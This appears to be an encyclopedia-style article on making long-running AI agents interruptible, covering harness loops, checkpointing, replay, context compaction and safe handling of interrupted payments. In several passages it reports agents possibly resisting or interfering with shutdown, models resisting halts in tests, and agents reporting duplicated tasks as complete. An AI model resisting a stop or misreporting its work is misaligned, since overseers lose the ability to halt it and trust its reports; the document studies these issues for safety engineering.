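# Interruptibility of AI agents that run long, multi-step tasks

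## What it means to interrupt a long-running agent

An AI agent is a language model that an ordinary program, called the harness, runs in a loop. The harness carries out the actions the model requests, returns the results, and prompts the model for the next action. An agent is interruptible if authorised people can halt it while it is running and it does not work against the halt. People had little reason to require this when language models only answered questions, but agents now work on a single task for hours and change files, databases and accounts outside the conversation. Stopping an agent partway through a task has become a problem for engineers, decision theorists and, more recently, lawyers.

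Interrupting a chatbot cuts off an answer that would have taken seconds to finish, but interrupting an agent can leave a long task half done. Suppose someone asks an agent to migrate a company's codebase from one software framework to another. The agent reads and edits files, runs the tests, and edits again in response to errors, perhaps for an afternoon. Someone may need to stop it at any step, for example because it has misread the request or because a colleague needs the same files. Some files will then be in the new framework and some in the old. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, traces the difference between an agent and a chatbot to tools. An agent has direct access to file systems, browsers, outside services and the command line, so it takes actions that a chatbot would only describe.

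### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on permissions and the working folder, and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command and report the output". If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the request and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends it back. This repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool call, and then the harness returns control to the user. Bolin calls everything from the user's request to that final message a turn, and one turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. The full sequence of messages, actions and results in one run is the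 agent's trajectory.

The model's output takes effect only when the harness acts on it. A tool call to delete a folder is just text until the harness runs it, and the harness can instead hold it back, show it to a person for approval, or drop it. According to the summary of ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the model does the reasoning at each step, while the harness runs commands, collects outputs, manages permissions and decides when the loop ends. The harness also keeps the memory of the run. Bolin explains that Codex sends the whole conversation with every request, so each request is complete in itself and the provider need not store anything between requests. The harness can therefore halt the agent by sending no further requests, whatever the model last wrote.

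Stopping is harder than that suggests, because the harness does not control everything it starts. A running command may continue after the loop ends, as may any separate program it started. Bolin also notes that Codex's sandbox, which limits what a command can touch, covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits. Perez likewise notes that, in agentic systems generally, stopping an activity in one place can leave it running in another.

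The effect of an interruption also depends on when in the cycle it happens. If the user interrupts while the model is still producing text, or after it makes a tool call but before the call runs, nothing outside the agent has changed since the last command. The gap before the call runs is the least disruptive time to interrupt. Interrupting during execution can be very disruptive, because a command meant to rewrite four hundred files may have rewritten only half of them.

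An interruption is any outside act that halts or redirects an agent before it has finished. An agent that pauses to ask the user a question has stopped on its own, which is poor evidence of what it would do if someone else told it to stop. The ordinary end of a run isn't an interruption either, because the model ends the run itself by writing a reply without a tool call.

### How long agents run, and how much they can do

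Most turns are too short for interruption to matter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, its coding agent, lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. New users let the tool run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted also rose, from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching and stepping in, which is plausible, though the data come from one product. If it is right, supervision depends more than it used to on being able to halt a run.

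Turn lengths show how long people let agents run. The usual measure of how much work an agent can do on its own is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

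Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long enough. The suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 were eight hours or longer, as METR (2026) reported in January, and only five reach 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Estimates below 16 hours were already imprecise. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

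METR published its next round of results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks on that suite that take a person about a working week. Because that figure is second-hand, "at least 16 hours" remains the better-supported lower bound.

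According to METR, the horizon measures how hard a task is for a human, so neither number is a running time. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, and a 16-hour task might occupy an agent for a few hours. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. OpenAI found a lower ceiling on its own research tasks. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents working alone succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Even on tasks of this length, an agent could be well into its work when a person decides it should stop.

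### Pause, redirection, cancellation, shutdown

Perez objects to the phrase "kill switch" partly because it implies that stopping is a single act that switches a machine from running to not running. The objection matters in practice for agents, because people who interrupt them want quite different outcomes.

Pausing an agent means stopping it with the intention of resuming later. The task stays the same, and the harness keeps the trajectory, usually as a checkpoint, a saved record from which the run can restart. Codex, for example, stores each conversation in a database so that the conversation survives a program restart and the user can resume it, branch a copy from it or roll it back (Vaughan, 2026, *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail*).

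Redirection keeps the run and changes its aim. The user breaks in to say that the migration should leave the payments module alone, and the agent continues under the amended instruction. This seems to be what people mostly interrupt for. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions the commonest reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 5% were changes of requirements. (Anthropic had its model Claude sort the reasons, so the shares are approximate.)

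Cancellation ends the task and leaves the agent available for another. According to the newsletter writer rickhigh, the Codex server cancels a running turn on request. About 14% of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample look like cancellations, because the users had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, hanging or excessive, and those complaints could lead to almost any of the four kinds of interruption.

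Shutdown ends the agent itself. The mildest form closes the process that runs the harness. Perez describes two stronger kinds: some revoke the agent's identity and authorisations, so that any surviving part could no longer log in anywhere, and others act on the underlying hardware.

Interruptions differ in how they affect an agent that has come to favour finishing its task. A paused agent can still finish, and a redirected agent can finish a different task. Cancellation and shutdown prevent it from finishing at all, so if an agent resists any interruption, it is more likely to resist these. Everyday use mostly produces a record of good behaviour under pauses and corrections, which is weak evidence of how an agent would respond to shutdown.

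### What a halt can cost

Interrupting an agent first puts its work and the consistency of whatever it was changing at risk. The model keeps nothing between requests, so if the trajectory is lost, a new run has to begin from the original instruction, in a half-changed codebase with no record of why it was changed. The lost hours may matter less than the mixed state, because a codebase that works in either the old framework or the new one may not start with a mixture of both. In other fields, engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition in which a system can stay stopped without causing further harm, and the European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can be brought "to a halt in a safe state". Reaching a safe state usually takes work. Perez observes that an escalator is generally safe as soon as it stops, but in a process plant an abrupt stop can cause the very release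 it was supposed to prevent, so operators shut the plant down in a set order.

It is hard to say how often agents resemble the plant. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls looked irreversible, with an email to a customer as the typical case. That is reassuring about single actions but less so about sequences, because the half-migrated codebase is broken even though each edit to it is reversible.

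An agent may also resist being stopped. Training that rewards finished tasks may make it favour finishing, so it might postpone a stop, ignore it or interfere with it. According to Perez, this separates agents from every earlier machine the law has had to stop, because a train resists only through momentum, whereas a capable enough agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it. Some language models have behaved this way in controlled tests, at rates that depend heavily on the model and the instructions.

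The two problems also interact. A user who knows that a halt will ruin three hours of work will hesitate to order one. If an agent keeps running after a stop request, it may be moving to a safe state or continuing the task, and the user may not be able to tell which for a while.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most of the theory about why an agent might avoid being stopped uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself to score higher.

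The *state* is the situation in which the agent chooses. For the migrating agent, this is the condition of the files, the test results and everything else that bears on the task, although the model sees only the part in its trajectory. An *action* is what the agent does next, here a tool call or a message. The *reward* is the score it receives after an action, which in a long task may be zero at every step but the last. A *policy* is the rule, learned or given, that the agent uses to choose its next action. A language-model agent's policy is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An *episode* is one complete run from a starting state to an end.

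The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma) and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts against an earlier one. The quantity that training tries to raise is the discounted sum of rewards over the episode:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose the migration earns a reward of 1 only when all the tests pass, 200 steps after the start. With γ = 0.99, that reward is worth 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, at the start and about 0.61 at step 150. If a person ends the episode before the finish, the agent collects nothing, so it loses more the closer it is to finishing. With γ = 1, the loss is 1 whenever the person stops it. These figures assume that the agent was certain to succeed. Whether a trained model behaves as though it were calculating this loss is an empirical question.

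### Three properties that are easy to confuse

Interruptibility, as defined at the outset, is a property of the whole system in use, and a system can have one half of it without the other. A harness that can cut off any model at any step provides the first half, even if the model would otherwise have carried on. The second half is present when a model always winds up its work cooperatively after being told to stop, but this is of limited help if nobody authorised can reach the model.

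*Safe interruptibility* is a narrower, formal property that Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong defined in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). It requires that interruptions during training do not, in the limit, change what the agent learns to do. The terms are easy to confuse because Yudkowsky's encyclopedia entry *Interruptibility* (2017) uses the plain name for this learning property, paraphrased as the requirement that an interrupted agent "must not learn to avoid future interruptions". Yudkowsky notes that the method changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so it does not affect an agent that foresees being switched off before this has ever happened to it. An agent that was never interrupted during training has learned nothing from interruptions and could still ignore the first stop request it receives.

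*Corrigibility* is the broadest of the three. Yudkowsky describes a corrigible agent as one that allows its creators to correct what they see as their mistakes in making it, and he treats interruptibility as a subproblem of corrigibility. An agent that stops as soon as anyone asks is interruptible, but it is not corrigible if it misleads its developers about what it had been doing or works to keep them from retraining it.

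## Saving an agent's state so that it can be restarted

Someone who halts the migrating agent can resume its work later only if something outside the model has recorded that work. The harness already has much of this record because it sends the model the whole conversation with every request. But the agent also relies on other state, some of which is harder to save.

### What an agent's state consists of

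The trajectory, including tool results, is the easiest part of an agent's state to save. It usually contains the agent's plan, as a list the model wrote for itself, although some harnesses keep the plan in a separate file. All of this is text, so the harness can write it to a file or database during the run. The project files are already on disk, but they keep changing, so each saved trajectory needs a copy of the files from the same moment.

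Running processes are harder to save than files. If the agent has started a test server, the server's working data exists only in memory, so a copy of the project folder won't include it. Specialised software can freeze a process and write its memory to disk, or save the whole virtual machine. Open connections are harder still, because each one also depends on another computer, which won't keep it open for days. According to LlamaIndex's *durable workflows*, a documentation page for an agent framework, a single value that the software cannot encode makes the whole snapshot fail, so developers should keep open connections out of the saved data.

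*TenonAgent* (2026) turns these limits into a test of whether a harness can safely discard an agent's sandbox and rebuild it later. Every action must run as a fresh process, and no later action may depend on a background program, an open socket, a shell session or the memory of a running interpreter. All lasting changes must go into designated folders. The current action and everything it started must have ended, and their outcomes must be recorded. If the agent still needs a server it started, the controller keeps the sandbox running.

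Credentials are text and would be easy to save, but there are good reasons not to. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps the tokens for custom tools in a vault outside the sandbox. A proxy fetches them when the model calls a tool, so code that the model writes can't read them. A saved permission may also be out of date by the time the run restarts. When someone starts a new copy of an agent from a checkpoint in *Agent libOS* (2026), the system checks the saved permissions again and drops any that have expired or been revoked. Without that check, restarting an agent could restore access that someone had withdrawn to stop it.

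*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 12 agent systems by what their checkpoints restore. General frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI restore their own records of the conversation, intermediate results and pending steps. Coding agents such as Cline and Claude Code also restore project files, typically from a hidden Git repository separate from the user's own. E2B, which provides cloud sandboxes, restores the files and memory of a whole machine, including running processes.

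Restoring only part of an agent's state can leave the parts inconsistent with each other. Cline lets the user roll back the files, the task history or both. If the user rolls back only the files, the model continues from a conversation in which it has already converted modules that are now back in the old framework. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mismatch in a process that keeps using file contents held in its memory after they no longer exist in the files.

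### Snapshots at step boundaries

The simplest technique is to save when neither the model nor a tool is running, which happens twice in each cycle of the agent loop. The harness can save after the model replies with tool calls but before running them, and again after the tools finish but before sending the next request. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit, calls these points `after_model` and `after_tools`. A harness restarting from `after_model` runs the pending tool calls, and one restarting from `after_tools` sends the tool results to the model.

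If an agent crashes while a tool is running, the log shows a call without a result, and there is no way to tell from the log whether the command finished. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions, recommends logging any call with side effects before its tool runs, and each result before the user sees it. After a crash, the harness should tell the model plainly what is uncertain, because repeating a call that sent a payment or an email can do harm.

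LangGraph saves state on the same principle. A developer describes the agent as a graph whose nodes call the model or run tools, and the framework runs the graph in rounds called super-steps. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, part of the LangGraph documentation, LangGraph saves a snapshot after each super-step, containing the accumulated values, the nodes due to run next and a pointer to the previous snapshot. If one of several nodes running at once fails, the others don't need to run again, because LangGraph has already stored their outputs.

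How much work a LangGraph agent can lose in a crash depends on a setting. In "exit" mode, LangGraph saves only when the run ends or pauses for a person, so a crash three hours into a run with no pauses loses all three hours of work. In "async" mode, it saves in the background while the next step runs. The documentation is inconsistent about "sync", the strictest mode. LangChain's *Durable execution* page for Python says that every checkpoint is on disk before the next step starts. The JavaScript page says that steps can proceed before the writes complete, so a crash can still lose recent checkpoints. A developer who relied on the Python page while using the JavaScript version would overestimate what survives a crash.

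Snapshots also don't record what happened inside a step. *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* (van Dongen, 2026) gives the example of a tool that calls an outside service, sends an email and writes to a database. If the process dies after sending the email, restarting from the last snapshot repeats the service call and the email, because there is no record that they finished.

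### Durable execution and replay

Durable execution closes that gap by logging every completed step and replaying the log after a restart. Suppose the migrating agent crashes after 40 tool calls. The recovery software restarts the harness program from the beginning. When the program requests the model's first reply, the software returns the logged one without contacting the provider, and it then returns the logged output of the first tool call without running the command. The program quickly repeats this through all 40 calls. At the first step with no record, it calls the model and the run continues. In van Dongen's example, the tool would resume at the database write.

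The log must hold enough information to replace the real calls during replay. In *AgentRewind* (2026), each record has an identifier, a label (model call or tool call), and a hash (a short fingerprint) of its input. A model record also stores the messages sent, the settings, the tool descriptions and the reply, while a tool record stores the arguments, the returned value and any error. Replay doesn't rebuild the project folder, so *AgentRewind* restores the files separately from a Git commit made at the same point in the run.

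The recovery software reuses the old replies because the model might answer differently the second time. Language models normally choose each word partly at random. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that hosted models still vary at a "temperature" of zero, the setting meant to remove that randomness, because rounding in computer arithmetic depends on the order of operations and on how many requests the server processes together. Some current models don't accept a temperature setting. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed did reproduce its replies exactly, but few agents run that way.

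If the model is asked again for a reply and gives a different one, everything after that point in the log becomes invalid. For example, the agent's seventeenth reply may have been to convert the payments module, but when asked again the model chooses the reporting module. The later results in the log then belong to tool calls that the model didn't make in the new conversation, and the project folder contains edits that the new conversation doesn't mention. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) therefore proposes logging every model output and tool response of a task. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) adds a strict mode that compares a replay with the log event by event and reports the first difference.

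LangGraph uses "replay" to mean nearly the opposite. Replaying from an old checkpoint in LangGraph skips the steps before it and runs the later ones again, including model calls, so that a developer can see what else might have happened.

Replay works only if the program between the logged steps does the same thing every time. Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, which runs LangGraph agents on a durable-execution platform, requires any code that runs directly inside the replayed workflow to be deterministic. *LogAct* (2026) objects that such platforms assume a control flow fixed in advance and an explicit way to undo each action, while an agent chooses its steps as it goes and may be unable to undo them. The control-flow objection is probably weaker than it looks, since a replay that returns the same replies will take the same branches, but the lack of a way to undo actions is a real limitation.

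Developers may also change the program during a long pause. Van Dongen imagines a fraud tool that scores transactions from 0 to 10, and a new version that scores them from 0 to 100. An agent that saved a 10 before the change and resumed after it would treat the most suspicious transaction as harmless. Van Dongen proposes that each run resume on the version of the code that started it. The post appeared on the blog of Restate, which sells a system that does this, so its criticism of ordinary checkpointing should be discounted somewhat, though its examples are valid regardless of the product.

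### How often to save

For ordinary computing jobs there is a standard answer. In 1974 Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, balanced the time spent saving against the time lost when a job fails. If a checkpoint costs C, the mean time between interruptions is M, and the job saves every T, then saving takes up a fraction C/T of the time. An interruption destroys on average half an interval of work, which adds a fraction T/2M:

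overhead ≈ C/T + T/(2M)

The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives Young's formula:

T = √(2CM)

If a checkpoint takes one minute and the agent is interrupted once per eight-hour day (C = 1, M = 480), the checkpoint interval T is about 31 minutes and the overhead is about 6.5%. If it takes one second, T falls to 4 minutes and the overhead to under 1%. Young's example was an IBM mainframe that took 15 seconds to save and failed every 14.72 hours on average, which gave an interval of 21 minutes.

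Agents usually save much more often, after every step. The formula partly explains this, because adding a few messages to a log takes very little time. If it takes a millisecond and M is still 480 minutes, T is under 8 seconds, which is shorter than many single steps. The formula also measures lost work only as time. A restarted mainframe job repeats the same calculation and gets the same answer, but an agent that loses its last four minutes of work may make different decisions the second time, and may repeat actions that other people have already seen.

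Young's assumptions also fit human interruptions poorly. He treated failures as random events at a constant rate, though he acknowledged that in practice they cluster. People interrupt when they notice something wrong, and the harness can save the agent's state after it receives the request and before it stops. Agents4Science's *Long-Lived Agent with Checkpoint/Resume*, a small teaching example, saves after each task and again when the user presses Ctrl+C. When restarted, it returns to the unfinished task first.

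The formula is more useful when a checkpoint includes the memory of a whole machine. Dong and colleagues found that E2B took about 1.07 seconds to save a checkpoint and 0.42 seconds to restore one, close to the one-second case above. Their own system, DeltaBox, saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. Saving took 10.83 milliseconds, while the agent was waiting for the model anyway, and restoring took 1.86 milliseconds. At that speed, Young's interval for one interruption a day would be about 25 seconds.

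Dong and colleagues also measured recovery without any saved process memory. Copying the files back, restarting the agent and repeating its earlier actions took 14.2 seconds. About half of that time went to repeating the actions, which takes longer in longer runs. Their test agents constantly went back to explore other branches of a problem, and these delays took up 39% to 51% of the total time on the existing systems. Someone who pauses an agent once in an afternoon would hardly notice 14 seconds, so for ordinary interruptions the completeness of the restored state matters more than speed.

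### How documented designs differ

*Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context* (Saboo and Dong, 2026), a Google tutorial for its Agent Development Kit, shows how to build an agent that guides a new employee through two weeks of paperwork. The workflow has six named steps, and each tool call updates the current step in a database, outside the conversation. The agent's program can shut down entirely while the employee is signing documents. A message from the signing service restarts it, and the software updates the current step before the model runs again. The model reads that step from its instructions instead of working it out from old messages.

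Saboo and Dong chose this because models that resume with a long history often "remember" approvals that nobody gave, although they offer no figures. They also write that the agent cannot skip a step because the state machine enforces the order. But in their printed code, the order appears in the instructions to the model, and the tool that sends the welcome packet sets the new step without checking the old one, so the sequence depends on the model following its instructions.

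AWS's *AGENTREL03-BP03 Implement comprehensive state management and checkpoint-based recovery* describes two services that save state. AgentCore Runtime keeps an agent's files when the agent is stopped and restarted. Step Functions records a workflow's state at every transition, so the workflow can restart from the step that failed. AWS tells developers to make each step idempotent (running it twice has the same effect as running it once) before adding checkpoints. It also recommends giving checkpoints an expiry date.

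A Strands checkpoint records only the agent's position in its loop, so developers must pair it with a separate session manager that stores the conversation.

Anthropic originally kept the conversation log, the harness and the sandbox in a single container, so if the container died, the session was lost. After a failure of this kind, Anthropic changed the design, and Managed Agents keeps the log outside the harness and the sandbox. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the log as an append-only record of every model call, tool call and result. When a harness crashes, a new one loads the log and resumes from the last event. When a sandbox dies, the model receives a tool-call error and can request a new sandbox, which starts from a standard recipe. Anything that existed only in the old sandbox is presumably lost.

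An earlier Anthropic pattern, from November 2025, stores progress in the project itself. According to AI Engineer (2026), an initial agent turns a request such as "build a browser" into a list of features marked as passing or failing their tests, a progress file, a Git repository and a start-up script. A new session can then use those files to work out where to resume. Anthropic also found that such designs can become outdated when the model changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared the limit of its context window, so the engineers had the harness reset the context. Claude Opus 4.5, the next model they tried, didn't do this, so the resets were no longer useful.

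Agent frameworks don't always resume interrupted tasks as promised. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks with scripted workflows and no language model, so that any difference came from the framework. CrewAI repeated completed steps, although its documentation promises to resume without doing so. LangGraph kept finished work when a person paused the run but repeated some of it after Khan killed the process. Pydantic-graph could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step. These results cover particular versions, come from one researcher who had not yet released the test code, and don't show how often such failures occur in practice.

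Recovery software also has to tell a deliberate stop from a crash, so that it doesn't automatically restart a run that a person has cancelled. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* lists a failure of this kind as believed possible but not observed, in which a leftover crash marker makes the next restart continue work that someone had stopped. In the same harness, running commands died with the engine in three out of three crashes but carried on after a user pressed Stop. Strands returns a separate "cancelled" result when someone cancels a run at a checkpoint, so the surrounding software can tell the cancellation from a crash.

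Since version 1.2, LangGraph has had an orderly stop, which waits for the current super-step to finish and then saves a checkpoint. A step that is retrying a failed operation continues until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. LangChain advises developers who need a hard limit to add a timeout. The checkpoint is clean, but a user who wants the agent to stop immediately may have to wait.

### What a summary can leave out

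Long runs can also lose state without any interruption. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the history nears that limit, usually at 90% to 95% of it, the harness has a model summarise the work so far and continues from the summary, a process called context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that whatever the summary omits does not reach the model in later steps. If the harness then saves a checkpoint of the shortened conversation, an agent restarted from that checkpoint will also lack the omitted information.

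Instructions about how to do a task seem especially likely to be lost when an agent's context is summarized. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives the example of a mailbox agent whose summary omits the user's condition and describes the job only as deleting promotional and spam emails.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured which instructions are lost when an agent's history is repeatedly summarized, or compacted, during long coding runs. One benchmark asked an agent to rebuild an existing program under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no wrapping or deriving from the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. In real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave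 alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The exact proportions are uncertain because the rebuilding tests covered only two programs and another model judged which rules each summary still contained.

The loss barely affected task scores. For the two models with windows of a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compacting earlier or later made no measurable difference. Salle and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks, which have fixed goals and leave the agent's progress on disk, where it can reread its files. The agent can't recover a rule this way if the rule exists only in the conversation. They did not test instructions about stopping, but "stop and ask me before you touch the payments module" is the kind of instruction that compaction dropped most often. An agent that ignored it after a summary might appear to be resisting the user when it no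 longer had the instruction.

Storing the full history helps only if the agent goes back to it. Anthropic's session log keeps earlier events, and the harness can fetch them. When Salle and colleagues saved the full conversation to a file and told the agent where to find it, scores did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on a benchmark of replicating research papers. The experiment measured task performance, not whether the rules survived, so it doesn't show whether a stored copy would preserve them.

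It is probably safer to keep standing instructions out of the summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes a separate extractor that finds the user's constraints and keeps them apart from the task summary. Google's onboarding agent similarly inserts the current step into the model's instructions every time it runs, and a harness could do the same with a user's conditions for stopping.

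## Pausing and resuming when actions have outside effects

Even a checkpoint that perfectly restores an agent's conversation, files and running processes may not undo the agent's effects on outside systems. If the agent emailed a customer after the last checkpoint, going back to that checkpoint removes the agent's record of the email, but the customer still has the email. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, explains that such effects often can't literally be undone because the agent doesn't own the systems that hold them. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any way to roll back.

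### An interrupted payment

Suppose an agent is paying 40 suppliers through a bank's online service. It has paid 22 of them, and the harness has just sent the request for supplier 23. Someone stops the agent, and the harness shuts down before the bank confirms the payment. The log contains 22 confirmed payments and one request without a result.

The request may never have reached the bank. The bank may have made the payment and only the confirmation went missing. Or the request may still be waiting in the bank's system and go through later. The log looks the same in all three cases, but the right thing to do on resuming is different:

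| What the resumed agent does | Request never arrived | Bank has already paid | Request still in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the payment | Paid once | Paid twice | Paid twice |
| Skips to supplier 24 | Never paid | Paid once | Paid once |
| Checks the bank's records, repeats if it finds nothing | Paid once | Paid once | Paid twice |
| Repeats with the original idempotency key | Paid once | Paid once | Paid once |

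Checking whether the first request went through before sending another can still lead to a double payment, because the first may still be in progress. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that no amount of checking can fix this unless the agent knows how long a request can take. Suppose an agent guarantees that the supplier is paid within some time T even if the first request never arrived. In that case, it must send a second request by T. If the first request is instead slow and goes through after T, the agent sees the same evidence up to T, so it also sends a second request and the supplier is paid twice.

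An idempotency key lets an agent repeat a request until it gets an answer, without repeating the action. Setting a supplier's status to "paid" is idempotent, since doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Sending the supplier $5,000 is not, so the harness attaches a unique string, the key, to the payment request. The bank records the key, and if another request arrives with the same key, it returns the original result without paying again.

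The harness should save the key before sending the first request, because the key has to stay the same across retries. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a restored agent may rebuild a slightly different request, which the server then treats as new. Keys can also expire, and *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that an expired key doesn't justify a retry. A long pause therefore makes the key less reliable but the bank's records more reliable, because a slow request has probably gone through by then. After a weekend, checking the records may be safer than relying on the key.

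Li tested nine models on simulated business tasks, such as billing customers, and made some requests fail in ways the agent couldn't diagnose. When the action had gone through but the confirmation was missing, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56% of runs. Making every action accept a key that identifies repeat requests lowered the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, because agents used keys when they were available. These were network failures, but a person stopping the agent at the same moment would leave the same gap in the log.

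Waiting before checking also helped, but it was reliable only when the delay was short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a two-minute wait gave 99% success. With delays from 40 seconds to two hours, a one-hour wait raised success from 36% to 84%, leaving duplicates in 16% of runs. Agents also duplicated actions less often when a service offered no way to check (13% of runs) than when it did (about 30%), because they usually asked a person when they couldn't check. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that the task was complete, so a person deciding whether to resume shouldn't rely on the agent's summary.

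Idempotency keys don't help if the receiving service ignores them. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran each task twice, once normally and once with the confirmation lost after the action had taken effect. Agents that retried without keys caused duplicates in 53% of trials. Attaching keys removed all the duplicates on the two payment tasks, where the server honoured them. On five other tasks, the server neither honoured keys nor had any other protection, and all 400 trials produced duplicates even with keys attached. The two models tested were small (3 and 8 billion parameters), so stronger models would probably cause duplicates in fewer than 53% of trials, but they couldn't make a server honour keys either.

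One uncertain payment need not hold up the others. Zhu and colleagues treat recovery as a choice among gathering evidence, waiting, retrying, undoing a step, continuing with independent work and handing over to a person. The agent could pay suppliers 24 to 40 while someone asks the bank about the payment to supplier 23. Models don't always choose well among these options. In one of their experiments, a filter blocked any step that could add a violation such as a duplicate. Two locally run models reached a certifiably complete result in 9 of 58 runs when given only the evidence, and in 30 of 58 when a planning program also recommended the next step.

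### Undoing an action

If the company decides to abandon the payment run after supplier 23, it needs to get its money back. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed a general method for handling jobs abandoned partway, called the saga. It divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action, such as a refund for a charge or a cancellation for an order. If the job can't finish, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, normally in reverse order.

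Compensation doesn't return everything to how it was. A refunded supplier still saw the payment arrive, so Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate. Zhu and colleagues add that a compensating action, like any other operation, needs permission and can fail. If the refund request times out, the agent faces the same problem it had with payment 23. Their system also won't undo a step while a later step that depends on it is still in place.

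Sah and colleagues sort actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. Sending an email is irreversible once it reaches the recipient, and so is disclosing a secret. The sender can follow up with a correction but can't make the recipient unread the email. Agents don't seem to take more care with irreversible actions. In Li's tests, agents repeated them without checking in 9.6% of uncertain cases, compared with 6.3% for reversible ones, though the difference could be chance.

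*SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to groups of agents by storing each step's inputs, outputs and dependencies, so the system can later work out what to undo. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes SagaLLM for relying on a language model to find the right compensating action and its inputs, because the model may invent them. This is a serious weakness if the original agent was halted for making mistakes. Developers can avoid it by specifying the compensating action for each tool in advance.

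Researchers also disagree about who should authorise compensation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that permission for an action should include permission to compensate for it if the conditions for the action later cease to hold. *Agent libOS* treats each compensating action as a separate operation that needs its own authorisation. Automatic permission is faster and is probably fine after a server crash, but separate authorisation seems safer after a deliberate stop. If someone halted the agent because it was paying the wrong accounts, automatic refunds would let it keep moving money.

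### Immediate and ordered halts

The uncertainty about payment 23 arose because the harness shut down immediately. If it had waited a few seconds for the bank's reply, the log would have contained 23 confirmed payments. Machine builders have a standard vocabulary for this choice, the stop categories of IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from a manufacturer of robot arms, gives them as follows:

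- **Category 0:** cut the power immediately.
- **Category 1:** bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cut the power.
- **Category 2:** bring the machine to a controlled stop and leave the power on.

A category 0 stop is uncontrolled. Each joint brakes as hard as it can, so the robot arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path until it is still. According to *Stop Category*, a page from the industrial supplier wenglor, categories 0 and 1 are suitable for emergency stops, but category 2 is not.

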